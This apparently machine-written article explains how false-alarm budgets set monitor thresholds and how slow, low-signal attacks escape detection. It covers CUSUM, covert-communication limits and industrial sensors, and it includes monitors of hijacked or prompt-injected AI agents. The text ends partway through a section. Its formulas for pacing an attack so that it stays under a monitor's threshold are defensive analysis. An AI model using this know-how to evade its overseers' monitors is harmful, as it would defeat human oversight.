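# False-Alarm Budgets and the Slow Threats That Monitors Miss

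## How a false-alarm budget sets a monitor's threshold

A false-alarm budget is the number of false alarms an organisation will tolerate from a monitoring system. It usually depends on how many alarms the staff can review. Banks watch payments for money laundering, companies watch their networks for intruders, and AI developers watch the use of their models for abuse. All of them handle far more activity than people could read, so software scores it and sends the most suspicious part to a person. Because people can review only so much, nearly everything else goes unreported, including some harmful activity. Harm done in small, ordinary-looking steps is especially likely to be missed, and it can continue until the total is large.

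### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A monitor scores each event, such as a payment, a login or a message to a chatbot, by how suspicious it looks. It raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. A person or procedure has to choose that threshold, and the choice affects how often the monitor raises false alarms and how often it misses real threats.

A monitor can make two kinds of error. One is the false alarm, or false positive, which NIST (2003), the US standards agency, defined for network monitors as an alert that comes from normal, non-malicious traffic. The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that raise an alarm. The other error is the miss, a harmful event that raises no alarm. The detection rate is the share of harmful events that do raise one. When the harm consists of many events, such as a theft spread over months, analysts sometimes count whole campaigns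 instead. A campaign counts as detected if any of its events raises an alarm. The rate for campaigns can differ widely from the rate for events, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing which it counts.

The base rate, which is the share of all events that are harmful, also matters, and the monitor has no influence over it. This rate is usually tiny, and people rarely know its exact value.

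Raising a monitor's threshold lowers both its detection rate and its false positive rate, from 100% when it alarms on everything to 0% when it never alarms. Researchers often summarize performance across all thresholds in one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful event scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

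An organisation runs its monitor at a single threshold, and a high AUROC does not guarantee useful detection at that threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a monitor that uses a language model's internal activations to predict whether an AI agent will carry out instructions that an attacker has planted in its data. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but with its threshold set for a 5% false-alarm budget, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out such instructions. The sample is small, and Gao set the threshold cautiously enough that the monitor raised no false alarms either.

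### From review capacity to a threshold

Suppose a monitor examines 1,000,000 harmless events a day and the staff can review 50 alarms a day. The false positive rate can then be at most 50 in 1,000,000, or 0.005%. This limit depends only on how many alarms the staff can review and how many events the monitor examines, so it is the same for every kind of harm.

Setting a threshold from the false-alarm rate requires an assumption about how harmless scores are distributed. If they follow a normal curve (the familiar bell shape), only 0.005% of them lie more than 3.89 standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above their average, so a false-alarm rate of 0.005% requires a threshold of 3.89. If harmful scores follow the same curve but average 4 standard deviations higher, a typical harmful event scores just above the threshold, and the monitor catches about 54% of harmful events. If they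 average only 1 standard deviation higher, a harmful event must score 2.89 standard deviations above the harmful average to reach the threshold, and the monitor catches about 0.2%.

| Upward shift of harmful scores (standard deviations) | Detection rate per event with 50 reviews a day | Detection rate per event with 500 reviews a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 2.9% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 19% | 39% |
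| 4 | 54% | 76% |
| 5 | 87% | 96% |

With ten times the staff, the organisation could lower the threshold only from 3.89 to 3.29. That would catch noticeably more of the harmful events in the middle of the table, but almost no more of those at the top. To catch half of the events with a shift of 1, the organisation would have to set the threshold at 1 and review about 159,000 false alarms a day. Real scores rarely follow a normal curve this closely. If harmless events produce extreme scores more often than the curve predicts, the threshold has to be even higher to stay within the false-alarm budget.

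*Partial VOROS* (2025), a paper on performance measures for classifiers, gives the general constraint that true and false alarms together must not exceed κ, the most that the staff can handle. True alarms also use up reviews, but when harm is rare there are too few of them to matter much. Gao describes the operator's problem as choosing the threshold that maximizes the detection rate while keeping the false positive rate at or below a budget α. In practice, the operator lowers the threshold until the false positive rate reaches α.

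An organisation may never write a threshold down and have one all the same. In work against money laundering, as *Do Transaction-Level and Actor-Level AML Queues Agree?* (2026) describes it, investigation teams have a fixed capacity and a scored queue determines which accounts they review. If investigators work down the queue until the day ends, the score of the last account they reach is the threshold in effect. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, includes an alarm policy that builds the link into a formula. The policy raises alarms on the top share k of recent scores, with

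k = k₀ / (1 + 0.25 × Q/N),

where k₀ is a fixed starting share and Q/N is the number of alerts waiting per analyst. With four alerts waiting for each analyst, the share is half what it would be with an empty queue. A payment that would raise an alarm on a quiet morning may raise none on a busy afternoon.

Sometimes nobody chooses the false positive rate. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) examines detectors that look for intrusions in records of how programs, files and network connections interact. These systems commonly set the threshold at the highest score in a sample of harmless data. If new harmless events resemble the old ones, each has a probability of 1/(N + 1) of exceeding that threshold, where N is the number of scores in the sample. The sample size therefore determines the false positive rate, and the 0.005% rate in the example requires 19,999 harmless scores.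 When Moon and colleagues reduced the sample for one detector and changed nothing else, the median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464.

### Axelsson's base-rate argument

The example so far treats the 50 reviews as a fixed resource, but what the reviewers find also matters. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that false alarms limit an intrusion detector's performance more than any weakness at recognising attacks does. He developed the argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000).

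He begins with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. The disease affects 1 person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick people who do. Most people guess a much higher figure because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

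For intrusion detection, write I for an intrusion, A for an alarm and ¬I for the absence of an intrusion. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that an alarm is real:

P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [ P(I) × P(A | I) + P(¬I) × P(A | ¬I) ]

Here P(I) is the base rate, P(A | I) is the detection rate and P(A | ¬I) is the false positive rate. Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, which makes the base rate 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.00002. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions.

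With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the site has about one false alarm a day. If the detector catches every intrusion, 66% of its alarms are real, and if it catches 70%, which Axelsson thought more realistic, 58% are. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the site has 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms are real even if the detector catches every intrusion.

The false positive rate affects the share of real alarms much more than the detection rate does, because the formula multiplies the false positive rate by 0.99998 and the detection rate by only 0.00002. The detection rate also cannot exceed 1, so raising it from 70% to 100% increases the share of real alarms by only eight percentage points. Keeping the detection rate at 70% and cutting the false positive rate tenfold raises the share from 58% to 93%. A designer who wants people to take alarms seriously therefore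 has to lower the false positive rate, and the easiest way is to raise the threshold, which also reduces detections.

Axelsson also calculated the probability that an event without an alarm is harmless, which is close to 1 whatever the detection rate. On his figures, even if a detector missed every intrusion, 99.998% of the events without an alarm would be harmless. Misses are so hard to notice partly because the events without an alarm look nearly the same whether the monitor detects most intrusions or none.

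Axelsson had to guess how many false alarms people would tolerate. He found no experiments in computer security, so he borrowed from research on power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that operators lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, later ran such an experiment with 52 volunteers, recruited largely through university computing courses and mailing lists. Each volunteer judged a list of simulated alarms, of which 50% were false in one group and 86% in the other. (The paper's "false alarm rate" is this share of alarms, not the false positive rate.) The volunteers with more false alarms were about as good at recognising the real ones, with a median sensitivity of 0.86 against 0.83, a difference that was not statistically significant. But only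 33% of the alarms they passed on for investigation were real, against 80% in the other group, and they took about 40% longer.

The experiment gives little support to the idea that people stop recognising attacks, at least within an hour's session and at 86%, but it does suggest that review capacity shrinks as alarms become less reliable. The average time per alarm rose from 15.6 to 21.4 seconds. At that pace, a team that could manage 50 reviews would get through about 36. Such a team needs a higher threshold than its headcount alone would suggest.

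Axelsson's arithmetic applies to current systems without much change. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors that examine the record of an AI agent's actions for signs that an attacker has taken over the agent. In the eleven published evaluations they reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, far more than any security team would expect to meet. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, a detection rate of 77% and a false positive rate of 19%. With attacks in 2% of sessions, it would send 203 of every 1,000 sessions to an analyst, and only 7.6% of those alerts would be real. With attacks in 0.1% of sessions, only 0.4% of alerts would be real.

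The kind of harmless traffic also matters. At the 2% attack rate, 11.7% of the same detector's alerts were real when all the harmless sessions were ordinary, but only 3.9% were real when all of them were designed to look suspicious. An organisation whose normal work looks suspicious will get more false alarms, and will then need a higher threshold to stay within its budget.

Axelsson acknowledged that his model assumed the base rate, treated all intrusions as one kind, and limited each to a single event. He noted that someone using a stolen identity might affect many more records, and that his scenario best described immediate attacks, in which the defender has had no chance to observe the intruder over time. A slow campaign, by contrast, unfolds over time and may leave traces in hundreds of events, each too weak to stand out.

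### One budget for the whole pipeline

Reviewers receive alarms from every detector their organisation runs, so the false-alarm budget must cover all the detectors together. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) introduces a benchmark of twenty kinds of fraud and error affecting AI agents that spend money on a user's behalf. Seven detectors, each set to a 10% false positive rate, together sent 47% of cases to review. The figure would have been 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%, if the detectors had made their mistakes independently, and the difference is probably due to some overlap between their false alarms.

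Srivastava and Paul dealt with this by combining the detectors' outputs into one score and setting its threshold to meet the 10% budget. In testing, the pipeline flagged 6.5% of clean sessions. The detection rate over all the attack sessions was 26% at a budget of 1%, 44% at both 5% and 10%, and 69% at 20%, so a detection rate is of little use to a buyer without its budget.

Adding a detector to a shared review budget lets an organisation find more kinds of harm, but makes it less sensitive to the kinds it could already find. Suppose seven detectors split the 50 daily reviews of the earlier example equally. Each may then raise about seven false alarms a day, so its threshold rises from 3.89 to 4.34 standard deviations. If only one of the seven can detect a kind of harm, and that harm shifts its score by 4 standard deviations, the detection rate for that harm falls from 54% to 37%.

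False alarms also add up when one detector examines the same case many times. An AI agent may make dozens of calls to other software during one task, and each call is another chance of a false alarm. If the rate is p per call and the n calls are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 5% rate, Gao gives chances of 22.6% after 5 calls, 40.1% after 10 and 64.2% after 20. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, which makes the chance lower than the formula gives. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) studies how to monitor AI agents that other agents try to recruit into leaking information. Its nominal 5% rate per call would have flagged about 69% of episodes if flags were independent, but the measured figure was 59% because flags fell repeatedly in the same episodes. An operator who reviews episodes therefore has to measure the rate per episode,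 since neither the rate per call nor the formula gives it correctly.

Even when a false-alarm budget is in the right unit, a monitor can exceed it once the traffic changes. Gao set thresholds for at most 10% false alarms, but they produced between 18.7% and 20% on new test cases. Staff who had planned for 10% would face nearly twice the work, and the obvious fix would be to raise the threshold again.

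### The blind region and four reasons for a miss

A monitor's blind region is the set of harmful behaviours that it has less than a stated probability of detecting at its current settings. The definition has to include the probability because the region changes with it. In the example with 50 reviews, the blind region at 50% contains every event with a shift below 3.89 standard deviations, while the region at 10% contains only those below 2.61. A harmful event can fail to trigger an alarm for four reasons: its score is below the threshold, an exclusion covers it, the monitor never examines it, or the monitor's memory is too short to connect it with other events.

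Overcharging in Agentic Commerce Bench shows how a false-alarm budget sets a threshold. The dishonest sellers in the benchmark are who they claim to be and deliver what they promise, but charge 15% to 70% more than they quoted. Honest prices also vary, with 14.6% of honest purchases costing over 1.15 times the quoted price and 4.8% costing over 1.45 times. To fit the 10% budget, the price check had to allow prices up to 1.45 times the quote. The pipeline flagged 3% of the overcharging sessions, a lower rate than the 6.5% of clean sessions it flagged by mistake. Srivastava and Paul estimate that catching substantially more would mean refusing about a fifth of legitimate traffic.

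An exclusion is a clause that stops a detection rule from raising alarms in a specified circumstance, such as when a company's own backup software copies many files at night. Activity that matches an exclusion raises no alarm, however high its score. Staff write exclusions to get rid of recurring false alarms, so the false-alarm budget leads to missed threats through exclusions as well as through the threshold. Exclusions also tend to outlast the problem that led to them, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that they accumulate and persist in repositories of detection rules.

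Some traffic never reaches the monitor, or reaches it without the information that would reveal the harm. Agentic Commerce Bench includes a seller who charges full price for a premium service and delivers a cheaper one. The benchmark's data does not record the quality of the service delivered, and the pipeline flagged 4% of these sessions, again no better than chance. Changing the threshold would not help, because the evidence is missing.

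A monitor can also miss a slow threat because it has too little memory. A memoryless monitor scores each event or session alone, while a stateful monitor accumulates evidence across events, sessions or accounts. Tan and Maxion (2002), in *Why 6?*, tested how limited memory affects a real detector, and their paper is an early source for the term "blind region". The detector, stide, slides a fixed-length window along a program's requests to the operating system and flags any sequence in the window that never occurred in normal operation. Tan and Maxion inserted unfamiliar sequences of two to nine requests, whose shorter pieces were all familiar, and tried windows of two to fifteen requests. Stide missed every sequence longer than its window, which happened in 28 of the 112 combinations of sequence length and window length. In recordings of real intrusions, one attack contained only one such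 sequence, six requests long, so windows shorter than six missed that attack completely. A second detector, which used the probability of each request given the ones before it, found all the inserted sequences at every window length tested.

Acting slowly helps an attacker mainly because the monitor has an alarm threshold and a short memory. It gains little against an exclusion or an unexamined channel, which hides a large theft as well as a small one. The monitor with 50 reviews catches a single event with a shift of 4 about 54% of the time. If the attacker instead spreads the harm over sixteen events with a shift of 1 each, the chance that any of them raises an alarm is about 3%. The sum of the sixteen scores is still 4 standard deviations above what sixteen harmless events would give, so a monitor that applied the same threshold to the rescaled total would again catch the harm about 54%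 of the time. To do that, it must know which sixteen events belong together. It must also allow for harmless totals that drift upward by chance, which limits even a test designed to add up small signs of a change, such as CUSUM (cumulative sum).

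## How much slow harm fits under a false-alarm limit in theory

Statisticians can calculate how much slow harm can escape even the best stateful monitor, and the amount depends largely on how often the monitor is allowed to raise a false alarm.

### Adding up 3,000 small shifts

Suppose an attack consists of 3,000 events and raises the score of each by 0.1 standard deviations. As before, harmless scores follow a normal curve and the threshold is 3.89. Each event in the attack then has about a 0.0075% chance of raising an alarm, compared with 0.005% for a harmless event. Over all 3,000 events, a memoryless monitor has about a 20% chance of raising at least one alarm, versus 14% if there were no attack. An analyst who receives an alarm during the attack has little reason to think it differs from the usual false ones.

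A stateful monitor could add the scores together. The 3,000 shifts raise the total by 300. Harmless variation goes in both directions and partly cancels out, so the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of events. Here it is √3,000, or about 55, so the attack raises the total by about 5.5 standard deviations. If the monitor raises an alarm when the total is at least 3.89 standard deviations above normal, it detects the attack about 94% of the time.

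This comparison favours the memoryless monitor, which had 3,000 chances to raise a false alarm while the test on the sum had one. If the test on the sum were also allowed a 14% chance of a false alarm, it would miss fewer than 1 attack in 100,000. As before, though, the test requires knowing which events belong to the attack.

Spreading the harm more thinly weakens the test on the sum too. If the same total of 300 comes from 30,000 events, each shifted by 0.01, the standard deviation of the total is 173 and the attack shifts the total by only 1.7 standard deviations. The chance of an alarm falls from 94% to about 1.5%. An attack on n events has an even chance of escaping this test when its total harm is 3.89 × √n. That is 213 for 3,000 events and 426 for 12,000, so an attack spread over four times as many events can do twice as much harm with the same chance of escaping.

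### The square-root law of covert communication

The same square root appears in research on hidden radio messages, where the theory of covert attackers began. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) considers a sender who wants to reach a receiver without letting a listener, called the warden, detect that anyone is transmitting. The receiver and the warden both hear the signal mixed with random noise. The sender and receiver share a secret codebook, and the warden knows everything else about their system.

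They proved that in n uses of the channel, the sender can reliably transmit a number of bits proportional to √n while the warden does hardly better than guessing. If the number of bits grows faster than √n, then as n increases, either the warden almost certainly detects the transmission or the receiver cannot read it reliably. The number of hidden bits can therefore grow without limit, but the number per use of the channel falls towards zero.

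The proof measures the warden's evidence with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how easily someone could tell two probability distributions apart. For distributions P and Q it is

D(P‖Q) = the average of log[p(x)/q(x)] when x comes from P,

where p(x) and q(x) are the probability densities of an observation x under each, and log is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical. For n independent observations, it is n times the divergence for one.

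For a weak signal of power s in noise of power σ², the divergence per observation is about s²/(4σ⁴), so halving the power leaves a quarter of the evidence. To stay hidden over n observations, the sender has to keep n × s² from growing, so the power must shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The total power sent is then proportional to n × 1/√n, or √n.

An older square-root law governs how much information someone can hide in an image, and *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) attributes the resemblance to the hypothesis-testing mathematics both laws share. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) gives an example where the square-root law does not hold. When messages are hidden in the timing of a queue, the amount of hidden information can grow in proportion to n if the parties share a long enough secret key.

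In the basic version of this problem, the warden knows when a transmission would start and makes one decision at the end. A monitor of live traffic has neither advantage, because the attack could begin at any time and the monitor has to decide after each event whether to raise an alarm.

### CUSUM and Lorden's result

E. S. Page, a statistician at the University of Cambridge, published a test for this situation in 1954. CUSUM keeps a running total W of the evidence that a change has happened, and works as follows:

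1. Start with W = 0.
2. For each new event, calculate the log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of how probable its score is under attack divided by how probable it is normally.
3. Add the result to W. If this makes W negative, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm if W has reached a threshold h. Otherwise, wait for the next event.

If harmless scores follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an attack raises the mean to μ, the log-likelihood ratio of a score x is μx − μ²/2. For μ = 0.1, a score of 2 adds 0.195 to W and a score of −1 subtracts 0.105. On average, a harmless event subtracts 0.005 and an attack event adds 0.005, so W stays near zero until an attack begins and then tends to climb.

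Without the reset at zero, a year of harmless events would push the total far below zero, and an attack would have to make up that deficit before it could raise an alarm. The reset also removes the need to know when the attack began, because W always equals the largest total obtainable by starting the count at some past event, or zero if every such total is negative.

The tutorial *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) contrasts CUSUM with Walter Shewhart's earlier method, which compares only the latest observation with a threshold. This method is a memoryless monitor, and people still use it widely because it is simple.

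Gary Lorden, a mathematician at Caltech, supplied the theory that explains how good CUSUM is. Much of his early work on detecting changes came from collaborations with researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) recount in *Beyond boundaries*. Lorden required the mean time between false alarms to be at least γ. He then asked which test has the shortest average detection delay in the worst case, whenever the change comes and whatever the earlier data looked like. For independent observations with known distributions, he showed that CUSUM approaches the best possible performance as γ grows, and George Moustakides later proved that it is exactly optimal. Lorden's formula for the delay is

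detection delay ≈ log γ / D(attack‖harmless).

The numerator is the evidence required, since a threshold of h = log γ is enough to keep false alarms at least γ apart on average. The denominator is the average evidence from each event in the attack. For a normal curve shifted by μ, this divergence is μ²/2, or 0.5 for a shift of 1 and 0.005 for a shift of 0.1.

Under this formula, false alarms can be made much rarer with little added delay. Making them ten times rarer adds log 10 to the numerator, which for a shift of 1 means fewer than five more events before detection. But Lorden's result holds as γ grows and the attack stays the same, and the formula no longer applies to signals as weak as a shift of 0.01. With γ = 10,000, it gives a delay of about 184,000 events for that shift, although the monitor would raise a false alarm after 10,000 events on average even without an attack.

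### An adversary who knows the false-alarm rate

An attacker who knows γ could choose a signal so weak that Lorden's formula no longer applies. *LPD Communication* (2019) considered a hidden radio sender facing a CUSUM detector and calculated the probability that the transmission ends before any alarm. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, studied more generally how long such an attacker can continue and how much harm they can do before the first alarm.

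They modelled the data as a continuous random walk. An attack gives the walk an upward drift μ, which plays the same part as the shift in average score. For a CUSUM detector designed for that drift, two exact formulas connect the threshold h to the false alarms and the delay:

γ = (2/μ²) × (e^h − h − 1)

detection delay = (2/μ²) × (e^(−h) + h − 1)

They defined damage as the drift multiplied by the average detection delay, which is roughly how much the attacker takes at each step times the number of steps before detection.

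For example, if γ = 10,000 and the drift is 0.1, the first formula gives e^h − h − 1 = 50, so h ≈ 4.01. The second formula gives a delay of 200 × 3.03, or about 605 events, if one event counts as one unit of time. The damage is 605 × 0.1, or about 61 standard deviations of a single event's score.

The table repeats this calculation for other drifts, with the CUSUM detector redesigned for each. It includes a memoryless monitor with a threshold of 3.72, which also averages one false alarm per 10,000 events.

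| Drift per event | CUSUM: average delay (events) | CUSUM: damage | Memoryless: average delay (events) | Memoryless: damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 305 | 305 |
| 0.3 | 114 | 34 | 3,180 | 955 |
| 0.1 | 605 | 61 | 6,760 | 676 |
| 0.03 | 2,560 | 77 | 8,880 | 267 |
| 0.01 | 5,640 | 56 | 9,610 | 96 |
| 0.001 | 9,400 | 9 | 9,960 | 10 |

Against CUSUM, an attacker does the most damage at a drift of about 0.033, which takes about 2,330 events to detect and causes damage of 77. A faster attacker is detected too soon to do as much damage, while a much slower one lasts longer but does very little damage per event. At a drift of 0.001, the alarm comes after about 9,400 events, when the damage is only 9. That is almost as long as the monitor would run before a false alarm if there were no attack, so the alarm is mostly a false alarm that happens to come during an attack.

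The memoryless monitor allows harm of up to 960, more than twelve times the worst case for CUSUM, at a drift of about 0.27. At a drift of 0.001, the two monitors perform almost equally. Memory helps most against moderately slow attacks, which also do the most damage to an organisation whose monitor has no memory.

The worst-case damage grows with the square root of γ. In the formulas, h depends only on γμ², so the most damaging drift is about 3.3/√γ and the damage it causes is about 0.77 × √γ. Quadrupling γ from 10,000 to 40,000 therefore doubles the worst case, from 77 to 154. For the memoryless monitor, the same change nearly quadruples the worst case, from 960 to about 3,500.

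Ramtin, Nain and Towsley's general result covers an attacker who reduces the drift as γ grows. If the drift shrinks more slowly than 1/√γ, the delay becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of γ. If it shrinks in proportion to 1/√γ, the delay grows in proportion to γ, and is about 56% of γ when the drift equals 1/√γ. If it shrinks faster, the delay approaches γ. Ramtin and colleagues call an attacker covert when the delay grows in proportion to γ, because the detector then has little practical value. Total damage grows fastest when the drift shrinks as 1/√γ, reaching the order of √γ. Reducing the drift faster lengthens the delay, but only to about γ, while the damage per event keeps shrinking.

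Many monitors examine separate events instead of a continuous stream, and no equally exact formulas exist for them. In *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) proved that the same formulas hold approximately, with the error vanishing as the signal weakens. The condition for staying covert is that γ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence stays bounded. They checked this for normally distributed data and for exponentially distributed data, a common model of the time between events. In the exponential case, the relative change in the rate replaces the drift. With γ = 10,000, the most damaging attacker would increase the rate of events by roughly 3%.

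A false-alarm budget determines γ. Suppose a bank runs a separate CUSUM test on each of 1,000,000 accounts, updates it once a day and can review 50 false alarms a day. Each account can then have one false alarm every 20,000 days on average, so γ is 20,000 days. In the worst case, an attacker could take a total of about 109 times the account's ordinary daily variation before the first alarm, or about $10,900 if daily totals usually vary by $100. Increasing review capacity tenfold, to 500 false alarms a day, lowers γ to 2,000 days and cuts the worst-case loss by a factor of about three, to about $3,400.

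Few attackers could wait for the full amount, because collecting it would take nearly 13 years with 50 reviews a day. A thief who wanted to last one year on average could take about $16 a day, for a total of about $5,800. Limiting how long an attack can continue may therefore protect an organisation as much as enlarging the review team would.

### Which way the assumptions err

Several assumptions behind these figures favour the defender, so real losses could be larger. The formulas assume that the harmless average is known exactly and never changes. In practice, an organisation has to estimate it from past records, and an average of N independent records has a standard error of 1/√N. With about 900 records, that error is as large as the most damaging drift in the example. Reducing it to a tenth of the drift would take about 92,000 records, all from a period when nothing else changed.

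Errors in the baseline can let an attack do much more damage before the monitor detects it. Suppose the organisation has designed its test for a drift of 0.033 but has set the harmless average too high by half that amount. An attack at that drift would take about 4,250 events to detect instead of 2,330, and its damage would rise from 77 to 140. Unlike random noise, such an error does not average out. An attacker who stays within it can keep taking a constant amount from each event, so the total grows in proportion to time instead of the square root of time. The problem is worse if the monitor keeps updating its baseline from recent traffic, because a slow enough attack becomes part of the baseline.

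The figures also assume that each observation is independent of the ones before it. In real traffic, busy hours tend to follow busy hours. If each score has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous one, and this correlation fades steadily over time, the standard deviation of a long total is about 1.7 times as large as the formulas assume. The test designed for a drift of 0.033 would then raise a false alarm about every 1,800 events instead of every 10,000. Lai extended CUSUM to dependent data, and *Quickest Change Detection* explains that the extended test has nearly the shortest possible delay when γ is large. However, it needs an accurate model of the dependence and cannot recover evidence lost to the correlation. In this example, even the best test would allow damage of about 133. If high scores tended to follow low ones, the defender would do better than the formulas predict.

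The table also favors the defender by assuming a detector designed for the attacker's exact drift. *Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection with Composite Post-Change Distribution* (2014) gives a lower limit on the delay of any test with a given false-alarm rate. CUSUM reaches this limit when γ is large and the size of the change is known, so a wrong guess about the drift can only make detection slower. With γ still at 10,000, a detector designed for a drift of 1 would let an attack with a drift of 0.08 run for about 3,610 events and cause damage of 289. The worst-case damage under this detector also grows faster than √γ, and more than triples when γ quadruples.

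A defender can avoid most of this loss by designing the detector for the most damaging drift instead of the most obvious one. With γ = 10,000, a detector designed for a drift of 0.033 limits the damage to about 77 at any constant drift, so the defender need not know the attacker's pace. However, this detector catches fast attacks more slowly. An attack with a drift of 1 would last about 66 events instead of 15, so there is good reason to also run a memoryless monitor for large, sudden harm.

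Assuming the attacker knows γ makes the damage estimate too high, though not by much. A drift three times the most damaging one would still do damage of about 61, and a drift one third of the most damaging one would do about 59. Even with a tenfold error, the damage would be 32 or 27, depending on the direction. Keeping γ secret is therefore a weak defence, because an attacker needs only a rough idea of how many alarms the staff can review and could guess that from the size of the organisation.

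Whether harm is proportional to signal multiplied by time depends on the kind of harm, so assuming that it is can understate or overstate the worst case. In their 2026 paper, Ramtin and colleagues allowed for other relationships by making the harm per event proportional to D^ρ, where D is the divergence and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. The worst case then grows as γ^(1−ρ). Proportional harm corresponds to ρ = 1/2, because the divergence depends on the square of the drift. If ρ is 1/4, a weak signal does more harm than its size suggests, and quadrupling γ multiplies the worst case by 2.8 instead of 2. Theft of secrets may fit this case, since copying a document discreetly can be worth nearly as much as copying it openly. If ρ is 3/4, a weak signal does less harm than its size suggests, and quadrupling γ multiplies the worst case by only 1.4. Industrial equipment that tolerates small errors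 without damage would be closer to this case.

All these calculations also assume that the first alarm ends the attack. In practice, a reviewer has to recognise that the alarm is real, which may be difficult when no single event looks unusual. If reviewers dismissed half of the alarms raised during an attack, and the running total was reset to zero each time, the attacker would do twice the damage on average, or about 154 in the worst case for γ = 10,000. A reviewer who sees only the event that pushed the total over the threshold is especially likely to dismiss the alarm, because nearly all the evidence is in earlier events.

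## Laboratory tests on industrial sensors and network scans

Industrial plants are a good place to test these predictions because physical laws restrict what a sensor should report. If water flows into a tank at a known rate and none flows out, the level must rise at a known speed. Researchers can build a monitor from a model of the plant, vary the monitor's false-alarm setting, and measure how far false readings could push the plant without triggering an alarm.

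### Residuals, chi-squared and CUSUM

At each time step, the model predicts each sensor's reading. The residual is the actual reading minus the prediction. It is rarely exactly zero, because sensors are noisy and models are imperfect, but in normal operation it varies around zero by a known amount.

The chi-squared detector is a memoryless monitor that judges the residuals from each moment alone. With one sensor, it divides the residual by its standard deviation and squares the result, so a residual of 2 standard deviations scores 4. With several sensors, the score is

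z = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r,

where r is the list of residuals and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each one varies and how closely they vary together. If the noise follows a normal curve, z follows a standard distribution called chi-squared, and its average equals the number of sensors, m. Engineers can look up the threshold α that gives any false positive rate they want.

CUSUM can use the same scores, each of which changes its running total S to

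max(0, S + z − b),

with an alarm threshold of τ. The allowance b takes the place of the likelihood ratio, which would require knowing what an attack looks like. It has to be larger than m, or the total would climb even without an attack.

Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, tuned a chi-squared detector and a CUSUM detector to the same false-alarm rate and compared the harm an intruder could do under each. They simulated a chemical reactor with three sensors and assumed the worst case, an intruder who knows the model and the detector settings and can replace every reading. With false alarms on 2% of readings, the lasting error that the intruder could cause in the reactor's estimated state was 1.28 times as large under the chi-squared detector as under CUSUM.

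That ratio is √(α/b), so it depends on the allowance, b. Murguia and Ruths used b = 6, twice the minimum for three sensors, but they also give thresholds for smaller allowances. The table shows the largest deviation that would raise no alarm, calculated from those thresholds and given in standard deviations, combined over the three sensors. A brief deviation is one that lasts for one reading and starts when S is zero.

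| Detector, at 2% false alarms | Largest brief deviation | Largest lasting deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, α = 9.83 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| CUSUM, b = 6, τ = 4.1 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| CUSUM, b = 3.45, τ = 10.0 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| CUSUM, b = 3.15, τ = 12.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 |

A smaller allowance, b, lowers CUSUM's limit on lasting deviations but raises its limit on brief ones. Cutting false alarms from 2% to 0.1% raises the chi-squared detector's limits on both kinds of deviation from 3.1 to 4.0. With CUSUM, the operator can cut false alarms by keeping b fixed and raising only the threshold, τ, which leaves the limit on lasting deviations unchanged.

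In the theory, the attacker adds a drift to noisy data, so CUSUM always raises an alarm eventually. This test is harsher in one respect, because an intruder who replaces the readings can also remove the noise, and then CUSUM never raises an alarm. Only the plant's own tendency to settle then limits the error, which could grow indefinitely in an unstable plant.

Removing the noise can itself be detected, however, because the usual false alarms stop. If 2% of readings normally raise false alarms, the chance of 200 readings in a row without one is less than 2%. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek, Gao and Bezzo, 2020) describes a monitor for such unnatural patterns. The monitor checks whether positive and negative residuals balance over a recent window, and whether the residuals change direction as often as random ones would. Both checks draw on the same false-alarm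 budget as the main detector.

### Maximum deviation against time between false alarms

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) argued in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* that the detection rate is a poor measure of how well a detector works against an attacker who adapts to it. They first tried some simple attacks on a room-sized water treatment plant, with thresholds set for a 1% chance of a false alarm. A memoryless test and CUSUM both detected false readings from an acidity sensor, but only CUSUM detected a pump that kept running after the controller had ordered it to stop. CUSUM also detected every other attack they tried, which gave it a perfect detection rate.

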